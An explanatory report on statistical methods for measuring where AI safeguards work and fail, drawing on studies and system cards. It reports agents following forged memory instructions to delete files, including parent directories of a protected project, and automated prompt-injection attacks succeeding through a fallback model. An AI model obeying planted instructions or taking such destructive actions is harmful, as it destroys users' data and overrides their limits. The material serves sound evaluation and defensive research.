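A fitted surface is a poor guide to settings outside the range of the data. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave agents harmful tasks followed by random padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. It was lower at 800,000 tokens, although a curve fitted to the earlier results would have predicted a further rise. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. Some of these refusals may have little to do with safety, since both agents also got much worse at harmless tasks.

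Fu and colleagues' results show how much the shape can differ between models. These are the shares of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request, averaged over three ways of splitting it up:

| Model | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 44% | 64% | 60% |

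Longer contexts made GPT-oss much less safe, made Qwen safer, and barely affected Claude Haiku. The benefit of reasoning may not generalize across models either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that in four open models, the internal state at the first reasoning token predicted fairly well whether the model would refuse, and that the reasoning that followed had limited influence on the outcome.

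A lab can reuse the same test points for a new model but should be careful about reusing the old results. In *ProEval*, reusing results from models that behaved differently from the new one increased the estimation error by up to 100 times. Huang and colleagues therefore group models by how they score on other benchmarks, and make no estimate for a model whose group has fewer than three members.

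Settings that don't vary by degree can also move the surface. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the temperature at 0 and gave Llama 2 7B a system prompt describing a conscientious personality. The success rate of one attack rose from 2% to 58%, while that of a second rose by 4 points and that of a third did not rise. A polynomial in temperature and threshold can't predict such a jump, so a company that rewrites its system prompt should retest at least a few points near the old boundary.

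## How can evaluators find where a safeguard works and where it fails?

A safeguard's effect can vary with a system's settings and with what people send to it. For example, a filter might stop harmful requests in English but miss the same requests in Welsh. Doctors have a similar problem when a drug helps only some patients, and evaluators can use the statistical methods developed for that problem on AI systems with a few changes.

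### The effect under stated conditions

The quantity to estimate is the conditional average treatment effect, which Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, define as the average difference between the outcomes with and without a treatment, among units with the same features. For a safeguard it can be written

τ(x) = E[Y(off) − Y(on) | X = x]

Y(off) is 1 if a request leads to harm without the safeguard and 0 if it doesn't, and Y(on) is defined the same way with the safeguard. E is the average over all requests of a given kind, and x describes the configuration and the type of input. (Athey and Imbens subtract in the opposite order, but the order used here makes the effect of a useful safeguard positive.) In the invented chat-and-agent table, τ(chat) is 18 percentage points and τ(agent) is 8. These are the simple effects described earlier, but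 x can also include features that the experimenter never set, such as the length of a request.

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, provides a real example. An agent's memory contained a forged record telling it to delete files. The system prompt was either permissive or restrictive, and the restrictive one gave read-only access and prohibited deletion. Leong used one fixed attack and a set of ten new ones on five models, with 200 trials per cell. Two of the models deleted files often enough to be informative:

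| Model | Attack | Permissive prompt | Restrictive prompt | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Fixed | 96% | 40.5% | 55.5 points |
| o4-mini | New | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed | 24% | 0% | 24 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | New | 7% | 0% | 7 points |

The restrictive prompt had its largest effect on o4-mini with the fixed attack, but that combination was still by far the most dangerous with the prompt in place. The prompt had no effect on the new attacks because there was nothing to prevent, so that result isn't evidence of weakness. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so these effects reflect both changes together.

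### Running the same prompt both ways

An evaluator can run a language model on the same prompt from the same starting point, once with the safeguard and once without. Outputs vary randomly, so one pair of runs is only a sample, but the evaluator can repeat it. A doctor never sees both outcomes for one patient, who either takes a drug or doesn't. Athey and Imbens cite this as the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and medical trials get around it by comparing averages over randomly chosen groups.

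Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests to the invented agent, and 20 succeed with the filter off and 12 with it on. Let b be the number that succeed only with the filter off, c the number that succeed only with it on, and n the number of requests. Then

variance of the reduction = (b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n²

If the 12 successes were all among the original 20, then b = 8 and c = 0, and the 8-point reduction has a standard error of 2.7 points. If the two sets of outcomes were independent, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and the evaluator would need 3.6 times as many requests for the same precision.

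Pairing runs with and without a safeguard removes less noise when agent runs are long, because the paired runs diverge. For example, if a filter blocks the agent's third step, the agent tries another route, receives different tool results and makes different random choices. By step 40, the two runs may share little except the task. The average difference is still a fair estimate of the filter's effect. To reduce the noise, evaluators can run each task several times in both conditions and compare the averages for each task. They can also save the agent's state just before the filter first intervenes and continue from there many times with and without it, although this measures the effect only in runs where the filter intervenes.

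The usual formulas may understate the noise in evaluation results. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent yes-or-no trials would, especially for agents.

Paired runs must also not affect each other. Athey and Imbens assume that treating one unit doesn't affect another's outcome, and an agent that keeps memory or files between runs breaks this assumption. The rate limit in Maiorano's test also broke it, because earlier requests determined whether the server accepted later ones. Each run should therefore start from a fresh copy of the environment.

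### Regression with interactions chosen in advance

With a few cells and plenty of runs, an evaluator can simply subtract one rate from the other in each cell. Regression becomes useful when there are more factors. For the invented table, let S be 1 when the filter is on and A be 1 for the agent:

log-odds of harm = b₀ + b₁S + b₂A + b₃SA

The four rates give b₁ = −2.51, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 1.90. The filter therefore lowers the log-odds of harm by 2.51 in chat but by only 0.61 in the agent. Converted back to percentages, these are the reductions of 18 and 8 points.

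The method assumes that the analyst has included the interactions that matter. If the analyst leaves out b₃ here, and the four cells have equal numbers of runs, the fitted model wrongly shows a larger reduction in the agent (15 points) than in chat (11 points). This happens because the model estimates a higher risk for the agent both with and without the filter, and gives the filter a single effect in log-odds, which comes to more percentage points where the risk is higher.

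Adding every possible interaction creates the opposite problem, because some will look large by chance. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, describe the fear that researchers will search for subgroups with extreme effects and report only those. Clinical trial protocols must therefore name their subgroups in advance. A lab can do the same with interactions, but it will miss those it didn't anticipate. For example, few people would have predicted the clash that Chen and colleagues found between Spotlighting's eight-character markers and a defence that skipped shorter texts. Each interaction on the list also needs the large samples described earlier.

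### Hierarchical models

Sixteen cells with 50 runs each give sixteen noisy estimates, and some will look alarming by luck. A hierarchical model pulls each estimate towards the average of all the cells, and pulls hardest on the noisiest. In the simplest version,

pooled estimate = w × (cell's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of the cells)

w = v² / (v² + SE²)

where v is the standard deviation of the true effects across cells and SE is the standard error of the cell's own estimate.

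Suppose the average reduction is 13 points and v is 5 points. In one cell, the safeguard seems to raise harm by 2 points, with a standard error of 8 points. Then w is 0.28, and the pooled estimate is a reduction of 8.8 points. If the standard error were 2 points instead, w would be 0.86 and the pooled estimate would be a reduction of 0.1 points. More runs in a cell shrink its standard error, which moves the pooled estimate closer to that cell's own result.

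A hierarchical model assumes that the true effects in the cells are scattered around a common average. A cell with a specific fault may not fit this assumption. The text-only guard that Zhang and colleagues tested never received requests sent as pictures, so its true effect on them was zero. With few runs, a hierarchical model could still estimate a reduction of 9 points for the picture cell. The method is therefore less likely than separate estimates to produce a false weak spot, but more likely to miss a real one. An evaluator who knows of a possible blind spot should add a term for it to the model and also check the unpooled figures.

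Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute have built software for models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points each, whereas conventional t-tests need roughly 20 to 30 per group. The software is Bayesian, so the analyst also has to state a prior, the range of values they consider plausible before seeing the data.

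The prior strongly affects the estimates when there is little data. In one example, Luettgau and colleagues estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. They describe their priors as mildly informative, but the prior for the spread between domains has a scale of only 0.1 in log-odds. This prior did not distort the results with 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning responses, but with 20 responses in each domain, it would have removed most of the gap between the two scores. They recommend simulating data from the prior before fitting the model, which should reveal a prior this tight.

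Their equivalence rule is also risky for safety work. They treat two models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. A cell with hardly any data has a very wide interval, which could easily contain the interval of a cell where the safeguard works well. Evaluators could then conclude that the safeguard works equally well in a configuration they have barely tested. The fixed margin Gringras used avoids this.

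Pooling makes estimates steadier. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Some of that steadiness is automatic because a hierarchical model with little data relies on the average and the prior, so a steady estimate can still be wrong.

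The same statistical models can treat prompts as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out this approach for NIST. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Safeguard evaluators nearly always want accuracy on all similar questions, because attackers won't restrict themselves to the benchmark. On data from 22 language models, the hierarchical approach estimated this accuracy with narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions.

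Evaluators need to account for dependence between related prompts. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by similarity before fitting a hierarchical model. On benchmarks of resistance to attack, this reduced the average error by between 4% and 73%.

### Causal trees and forests

A causal tree finds groups from the data, whereas regression and hierarchical models need someone to define them. It begins with all the runs and tries every possible division, such as requests above or below 500 words, or agents with more or fewer than three tools. For each division, it calculates the safeguard's effect on both sides. It scores divisions higher when the effects differ a lot and lower when they leave small, noisy groups. It then divides each side again, and stops when further divisions no longer improve the fit on held-out data. The final groups are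 called leaves, and the effect in a leaf is the harm rate with the safeguard off minus the rate with it on.

Choosing a division because the effects on its two sides look different exaggerates the difference. Suppose the true effects are equal, the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, and the algorithm divides only if the difference exceeds 8 points. It will divide about one time in nine, and the measured difference in those cases will average 10 points. A tree algorithm that tries hundreds of divisions will find some like this.

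Athey and Imbens solve this by using one half of the data to find the groups and the other half to estimate the effects, which they call "honest" estimation. In the second half, the false 10-point difference averages zero. An evaluator of language models should keep both runs of a prompt, and all reworded versions of it, in the same half, because otherwise the second half partly repeats the first.

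Splitting the data increases the number of runs needed. In simulations with 500 or 1,000 observations in each half and up to 20 features, honest trees gave confidence intervals that contained the true effect as often as they should. But the simulated effects varied more, relative to the spread in outcomes, than a safeguard's effects usually would. If a tree has eight leaves and the safeguard reduces harm from 20% to 10% in each, getting the standard error in each leaf down to 3 percentage points takes about 280 runs with the safeguard and 280 without, or nearly 4,500 in total. Finding the groups takes about as many again. The combined total of about 9,000 runs is feasible for automated attacks on a chatbot but much harder for long agent tasks.

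A causal forest averages many such trees, each grown on a random part of the data, and so gives every type of input its own estimate. Wager and Athey prove that these estimates approach the true effects as the data grow, and show how to attach confidence intervals. They need three conditions:

- nothing that affects the outcome also determines, unmeasured, which runs get the safeguard;
- every kind of run appears both with and without the safeguard (this is called overlap);
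- outcomes change smoothly as the features change.

Paired runs satisfy the first two conditions in the configurations the evaluator has tested. The third condition fails where results change abruptly, such as at the token limit below which a reasoning model returns no harm score.

An evaluator can also test the forest's predictions by setting aside some prompts, running each with and without the safeguard, and checking whether the forest predicted the difference, at least on average over groups of prompts. Wager and Athey explain that researchers generally can't run this check on people, because they see only one outcome for each person.

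Later work has found limits to honest estimation. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) found that it often reduced accuracy, because forests that used all the data both to choose groups and to estimate effects could follow complicated effects more closely. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) found that it doesn't make estimates from very small leaves accurate. *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning and Its Implications* (2022) shows that even shallow honest trees can fail to approach the true effect for some inputs, however much data they get. This is a problem for safety evaluators, who may care more about one particular weak spot than about the average error. A lab with 16 well-defined cells doesn't need trees or forests, which are best for suggesting groups in large logs that the evaluator then tests again directly.

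### From the test mix to the deployment mix

Even accurate estimates for each cell can give a misleading average. In the invented table, the average reduction is 17 points if 90% of the test requests went through chat. If only 40% of the requests in deployment do, it is

0.4 × 18 + 0.6 × 8 = 12 points

The share of harmful requests that succeed with the filter on rises from 3% to 8%, even though the filter hasn't changed. This calculation, called reweighting, lets a company update its estimate without running new tests when usage changes.

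Reweighting can't make up for a small sample. With 900 chat requests and 100 agent requests, and no gain from pairing, the 17-point estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. The 12-point estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points because it depends mostly on the 100 agent requests. Splitting the same 1,000 requests equally would have reduced that error to 1.6 points, so a lab that expects usage to shift should give the smaller product a larger share of test requests than its current share of usage.

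The weights for harm should be each configuration's share of harmful requests, not of all traffic, because an agent might handle 5% of a company's traffic but half of the attacks. For false refusals, the weights should be each configuration's share of legitimate requests.

Every statistical summary depends on how much weight each type of task gets. In the HiBayES example, averaging all of Claude's responses gives an overall accuracy of 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate is about two-thirds, midway between the accuracies for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues prefer this estimate because sample size distorts it less, but weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and neither figure is a good estimate of accuracy for a product used mainly for coding.

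Reweighting assumes that the effect within a cell is the same in deployment as in the test. Suppose the agent's 8-point reduction is the average of 14 points on file tasks and 2 points on web tasks, with equal numbers of each in the test. If 80% of the agent's harmful requests in deployment involve the web, the true reduction for the agent is 4.4 points, and the overall figure is about 10 instead of 12. Splitting the agent cell into file and web tasks would fix this, but only if the evaluators recorded each task's type.

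Evaluators may not record a detail that affects the results. Leong delivered the same 50 attacks in two message formats, one ending with a tool's output and the other with a message from the user. Switching from the first format to the second lowered GPT-4.1-mini's deletion rate from 28.8% to 5.2% and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 19.2% to 54.8%. The formats also differed in other ways, such as the wording of the final request. These are changes in baseline risk, not in a safeguard's effect, but if a test labelled both formats "agent", its results from one would poorly predict results in the other.

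Reweighting can't estimate the filter's effect in an untested cell, because there is no measured result to weight. If the company adds a voice product that receives 20% of harmful requests, with chat and the agent at 40% each, the tested cells contribute 0.4 × 18 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 points. Assuming that 20% of requests would succeed in the voice product without the filter, and that the filter can't make things worse, the total reduction lies between 10.4 and 14.4 points. A regression or forest can produce a single number for the voice product, but only by extrapolating from chat and the agent.

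### When attackers choose the configuration

An average over ordinary usage overstates a safeguard's protection if attackers can choose the configuration. Someone who learns that the filter is weak in the agent will use the agent, so a company that reports an average reduction of 17 points will get a reduction of only 8 against these attackers.

An attacker would choose the cell with the highest harm rate while the safeguard is on, which may not be the cell where the safeguard reduces harm least. In Leong's two-prompt experiment, the restrictive prompt reduced the harm rate most on o4-mini with the fixed attack, but an attacker would still have chosen that cell because its harm rate remained the highest. The size of the reduction is more useful for deciding which safeguard to repair.

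Evaluators should include a cell in the comparison only if it has enough evidence, which means runs with and without the safeguard and some proof that harm was possible. In one of Leong's setups, Llama 3.3 70B deleted nothing in 100 trials even when the deletion was fully authorised, because the conversation ended on a tool's output and the model seemed to be waiting for a reply. After a user message saying "Yes, proceed", it made the deletion in all 50 trials. An attack success rate of zero in the first setup would have looked like perfect safety. Evaluators can catch this problem by running some authorised requests in every cell.

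Picking the worst of many noisy results makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. Suppose 16 cells all have a true harm rate of 10%, and each is tested with 100 attempts. The standard error in each cell is 3 points, and the highest of the 16 estimates will on average be about 5 points too high, so the worst cell will appear to have a harm rate of about 15%. With 64 cells, it would appear to be about 17%, so a lab that tests more cells will seem to have a weaker safeguard.

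Following the remedy Athey and Imbens use for trees, the lab picks the three or four worst-looking cells, tests them on new requests, and reports only the new results. It should retest several because the truly worst cell may have looked better than it is by chance in the first test. The lab can also calculate a one-sided 95% upper limit for each retested cell and use the highest as a cautious ceiling for all of them. This needs no correction for the number of cells, because the limit for the truly worst of them already has a 95% chance of being high enough.

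Which cell is worst can also depend on what counts as harm. In another of Leong's tests, 29 models each faced 50 differently worded attacks under a permissive system prompt, with a memory record containing an instruction to preserve a project directory. The original scoring rule counted a deletion only if the command named that directory. Many models deleted its parent directory instead, which on a real computer would usually destroy the project too.

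| Model | Named the protected directory | Protected directory or a parent | Any deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.0% | 28.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.0% | 39.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8% | 80.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 41.4% | 75.8% |
| Average of 29 models | 1.2% | 12.9% | 20.2% |

GPT-4o-mini looked almost safe under the original rule, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest model, but it was by far the weakest under the second. The second rule is clearly closer to measuring what the preservation record was meant to prevent, although Leong adopted it after seeing the data, which is normally a reason for suspicion. Two judge models read what the agents wrote after deleting a parent directory, and in 94% of cases they agreed that the agent had reported wiping the workspace, a parent directory or all the files.

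### When the hosted model changes

A company that uses a provider's hosted model doesn't control when the provider changes it, so the description of a configuration should include the test date. Leong's study, first posted in August 2026 and heavily corrected that October, directly compares results from two dates for one safeguard, an instruction to check the context for fabricated claims of authority before acting. Leong tested it in July and repeated the original script on 7 October, with 150 trials per condition. The table shows how often the models deleted the files.

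| Model | July, with instruction | October, with instruction | October, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.3% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 34.7% | 12% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% |
| o3 | 10.7% | 9.3% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |

In July, as in October, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 deleted the files every time without the instruction. The instruction's measured effect therefore grew from 33 to 100 percentage points on GPT-5.5 and from 83 to 100 on GPT-5.4. It was useless on GPT-4.1-mini both times. If a company rejected the instruction in July as too weak for GPT-5.5, that decision would have been wrong by October.

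Time may not be the whole explanation for GPT-5.5, because only 55 of its 150 July trials were valid. The others returned errors, and Leong says the effect of losing them can't be separated from a change in the model. That doubt hardly applies to GPT-5.4, which was missing only one trial, so something about the hosted system very probably changed. The change may not have been in the model's weights, since Leong reached the models through an institutional gateway that reports a model's name but can't prove which version answered.

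Two copies of a model can also differ on the same day. Some providers return a fingerprint that identifies the server setup behind each answer. In one cell of the two-prompt experiment, GPT-4.1 deleted files in 1 of 126 trials under one fingerprint and 16 of 74 under another, so the combined rate of 8.5% does not represent either setup. Most of the other changes over time that Leong lists are weaker evidence because the script, wording or mix of conditions also changed.

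Small changes to a safeguard's wording can look like drift. In a further test, GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 7 of 150 trials when given a short version of the checking instruction. Adding one sentence telling the model to proceed with its response to the user's request raised that to 49. With a longer version that also asked the model whether claims looked "authentic or fabricated", it deleted the files in all 150 trials. An evaluator who repeats a test months later has to reuse the exact text, or the comparison will mix drift with the effect of the new wording.

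With little effort, evaluators can alternate runs with and without the safeguard in a single session, so that a change in the model affects both equally, and log the date and any fingerprint with every run. Rerunning a small set of cells every month is a better check for changes than repeating a test on the same day. GPT-4.1-mini gave identical counts in five sessions on one day in July, which shows only that it was stable for about 15 minutes. If a cell used to have no failures and its failure rate rises to 5%, 60 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

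## What do AI companies report now, and what should a report contain?

AI developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Some recent cards cross safeguards with products, models and reasoning modes, so readers can calculate a few interactions. But the tables omit some configurations, including one that customers use.

### Thirteen of sixteen cells

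Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) crosses conditions most thoroughly in its results on indirect prompt injection. The safeguards were mainly classifiers that detect planted instructions and alert the model. The table shows the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded at least once within the stated number of attempts.

| Product | Attempts | Reasoning | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
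|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | Extended | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | Standard | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use | 200 | Extended | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Computer use | 200 | Standard | 85.7% | 64.3% |
| Browser | 10 | Extended | 2.1% | Not reported |
| Browser | 10 | Standard | 2.8% | 0.8% |
| Other tools | 100 | Extended | 21.7% | Not reported |
| Other tools | 100 | Standard | 14.8% | Not reported |

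In computer use, where the model operates a graphical desktop, the safeguards lowered attack success by about 21 percentage points in both reasoning modes. This may be only weak evidence that the safeguards and reasoning mode don't interact. The percentages match 11, 8, 12 and 9 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If this test also used 14, each reduction is a difference of three scenarios and has a standard error of at least 11 points, so a difference in benefit between the two modes could easily go undetected.

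The safeguards' effect also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. With extended reasoning, the safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts by nearly half, from 17.8% to 9.7%. Against an attacker with 200 attempts, they protected only about a quarter of the vulnerable scenarios.

No attacks succeeded in the coding test even without the safeguards, so the zeros there don't show that the safeguards are useless for coding. On the older Opus 4.5 with standard reasoning, the safeguards reduced the share of scenarios in which attacks succeeded in the same test from 17.5% to 7.5%.

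Each product also faced different attacks, so the table is not a sound comparison of products. Anthropic had switched to a stronger attacker for computer use because the old one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 with standard reasoning and no safeguards failed in 7.1% of scenarios against the old attacker and 85.7% against the new one. Changing the attacker alone can therefore produce a gap as large as the one between coding and computer use.

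Extended reasoning made the model less safe with other tools, although it helped slightly or made no difference elsewhere. An outside firm, Gray Swan, ran that test on 19 scenarios and kept them private, so Anthropic couldn't investigate the cause. The missing cells would have shown whether the safeguards made up for the drop in safety.

The same card has a rare table that shows how a safeguard affects both malicious and legitimate requests. Anthropic added two prompts to Claude Code, its coding agent. One was a system prompt with extra instructions, and the other was a reminder to consider whether a file is malicious. With both prompts, Opus 4.6 refused 99.6% of malicious requests, up from 83.2%, and completed 95.6% of legitimate ones, up from 91.8%. The older Sonnet 4.5's refusal rate on malicious requests rose about twice as much, from 63.1% to 95.1%. Anthropic added both prompts at once,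 so it isn't clear which of them helped. In its July and September cards, the equivalent test always includes the Claude Code system prompt, and Anthropic no longer reports a baseline without it.

### A classifier that hands attackers a weaker model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains a large interaction between a safeguard and the model it protects. The safeguard is a set of probes that inspect whatever a tool returns before the model acts on it. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with reasoning on:

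| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 72.7 points |
| Fable 5 | 86.9% | 34.1% | 52.8 points |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 44.1 points |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 3.7 points |

Sonnet 5 is by far the safest of the four models without probes, but Fable 5.1 is slightly safer with them. That 3-point lead could be noise, because all the attempts come from only 40 scenarios. The gap between a 73-point reduction and a 4-point one is much harder to dismiss. Different starting rates don't explain it, since the probes stopped 80% of the successful attacks on Opus 5 and 19% of those on Sonnet 5.

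The probes did much less against an attacker who kept trying. The attacker eventually succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them.

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test happened when an older model, Opus 4.8, answered in its place. Opus 4.8 takes over when a classifier detects dangerous cybersecurity content, which happened for about 64% of the requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

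These figures alone don't prove that the fallback caused the failures, because the requests that trigger it may also be the most dangerous ones. A fair test would repeat the same attacks with the fallback switched off. Two system cards for Claude Opus 5 come close to this. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) gave results for an earlier Gray Swan attacker without the fallback, and the September card gave results with it. The table shows the share of successful attempts, with reasoning on.

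| Opus 5 in coding | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback (July) | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Fallback (September) | 2.68% | 0.39% |

The fallback seems to add 2.1 points of risk without the probes and 0.2 with them, an interaction of 1.9 points. The tests were about six weeks apart, so something else may have changed. Still, the direction of the interaction fits what happened to Fable 5.1. Anthropic writes that it is working on "the interaction effects between the different classifiers".

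The problem also depends on which attacks are tested. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.06% of the time when the fallback model answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did. A company that ran only that benchmark would have concluded that the fallback was harmless.

### The claude.ai system prompt

Anthropic's cards also compare each model on claude.ai, the company's consumer product, with the same model on the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Only the claude.ai version has a system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Neither test includes the classifiers that Anthropic uses in production.

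| Result | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.3% | 98.5% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.09% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Good handling of self-harm conversations | 69% | 90% | 60% | 94% |
| Good handling of child safety conversations | 86% | 99% | 84% | 100% |
| Good handling of election conversations | 91% | 91% | 90% | 88% |

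For Opus 5, claude.ai gave 60% fewer harmful answers than the bare API and about five times as many false refusals, although these remained under half a percent. The benefit ranged from 21 points in conversations about self-harm to none in conversations about elections. Anthropic uses a different grading rubric for each topic and warns against comparing scores across them, so the exact differences between topics mean little. But a developer who builds a mental health product on the bare API should not rely on results from claude.ai.

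In the Opus 5 comparison, the 2.2-point gain on harmful requests mixes the effect of the system prompt with that of reasoning, because the API figures average results with reasoning on and off, while claude.ai always has it on. Fable 5.1 always reasons on both the API and claude.ai, so its 4.9-point gain is a cleaner estimate of the system prompt's effect.

Fable 5's score on claude.ai also changed between the cards. In July, the model gave harmless answers to 98.5% of harmful requests, the same as Opus 5. In September, the figure was 99.5%, a third as many failures as Opus 5. Anthropic attributes such changes to "routine evaluation updates". Fable 5's score on the bare API stayed at 96.94%, so whatever changed probably affected only the claude.ai test. Readers can't tell whether it was the system prompt, the grading or something else.

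### One model, two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos to vetted users, with some of those safeguards relaxed. Comparing them is a good way to measure what the safeguards do, because differences in the results can't come from the weights.

An automated audit partly used a factorial approach. It compared Mythos, which had neither cyber classifiers nor a fallback to older models, with Fable, which had both. Mythos scored slightly worse on helping with forbidden hacking because it lacked the classifiers. Fable scored slightly worse on several other measures because the older models answered some of its requests. A third configuration, in which the classifiers blocked requests without passing them to another model, would have separated the effects of the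 classifiers from those of the fallback.

The names "Mythos 5.1" and "Fable 5.1" don't by themselves identify a configuration. In the tests of harmful requests, which ran without production safeguards, Anthropic uses the two names interchangeably unless it distinguishes them. When it does, "Mythos 5.1" means the bare API and "Fable 5.1" means claude.ai. The main table of those results uses "Fable 5.1" for both settings. In the audit, however, Mythos has every production classifier except the cyber ones.

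Even carefully labeled results can list the wrong configuration. Gray Swan's "without thinking" tests of several Claude 5 models ran with reasoning on because the API's default had changed. In July, Opus 5's reported attack success rate in computer use was almost the same with reasoning (0.54%) and without it (0.39%). The corrected September figures are 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without. The estimate without reasoning is rough, since all 100 successful attempts came from 4 of the 14 scenarios, but the difference matters to a company that has turned reasoning off to save money.

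### What OpenAI's tests cover

OpenAI more often tests the model on its own. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it ran the main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks without the safeguards used in production. OpenAI explains that the jailbreak results therefore measure only one layer of its defences. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to check whether training has improved a model, but it can't show how much the production classifiers add, or whether they add less on a model that already refuses more. For conversations that hint at self-harm or violence, OpenAI ran the prompts both with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

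Comparisons between companies are weaker still. In Gray Swan's benchmark, the Claude models ran without their prompt injection probes, while models from other companies ran on public endpoints that may have had extra safeguards. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company. The gap is large, but it is unclear what safeguards the Gemini endpoint had.

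### Before and after mitigation

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Dillon Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, proposed that companies should at minimum test every frontier model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards indicates what someone could do after getting past them or stealing the weights, while testing with them indicates what remains possible when they work. A low harm rate with safeguards is ambiguous by itself, because the safeguards may be strong or the model may be incapable of the harm. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading companies had published and found that few had tested both versions.

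To measure the effect of safeguards, a report needs results with and without them on the same tasks. With all safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on the ExploitBench hacking benchmark. The contractor Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on and got no complete working exploit from that model alone. This is encouraging, but the difference between the two results doesn't measure the safeguards' effect because the tasks and methods were different.

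Even a perfect before-and-after pair gives only one simple effect, in one setup. It can't show whether the effect would be the same in another product, and if the company switches on several safeguards together, it can't show what each one contributes. Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 illustrates the second problem. Auto mode, the strongest protection in the test, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. These are the numbers of scenarios with at least one successful attack, with reasoning on:

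| Opus 5 in the browser | Without action classifier | With action classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without probes | 11 of 129 | Not reported |
| With probes | Not reported | 0 of 129 |

According to Anthropic, the product in this test, Claude Cowork, always runs the probes, even when auto mode is off. So no customer has the configuration in the top-left cell, and customers without auto mode get the one in the missing bottom-left cell.

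The two reported cells don't show whether both layers helped, because they would look the same if the probes had stopped all the attacks and the action classifier had done nothing. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently, since the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, and that may well be true. Testing each layer alone would be more informative on the older Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded in 81 scenarios without safeguards and in 1 with auto mode, than on Opus 5, where there were only 11 successes to prevent. If the scenarios are a random sample of similar ones, the true success rate behind the reported zero could be as high as 2.3%.

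### What medical trials report

Medical researchers have faced the same reporting problem. CONSORT is a widely used set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials, and in 2023 Brennan Kahan and colleagues published an extension for factorial trials. Under the extension, researchers should explain why they used a factorial design, state whether they expected an interaction, and identify which groups each main comparison involves. They should also report the estimated interaction and its precision for each main comparison.

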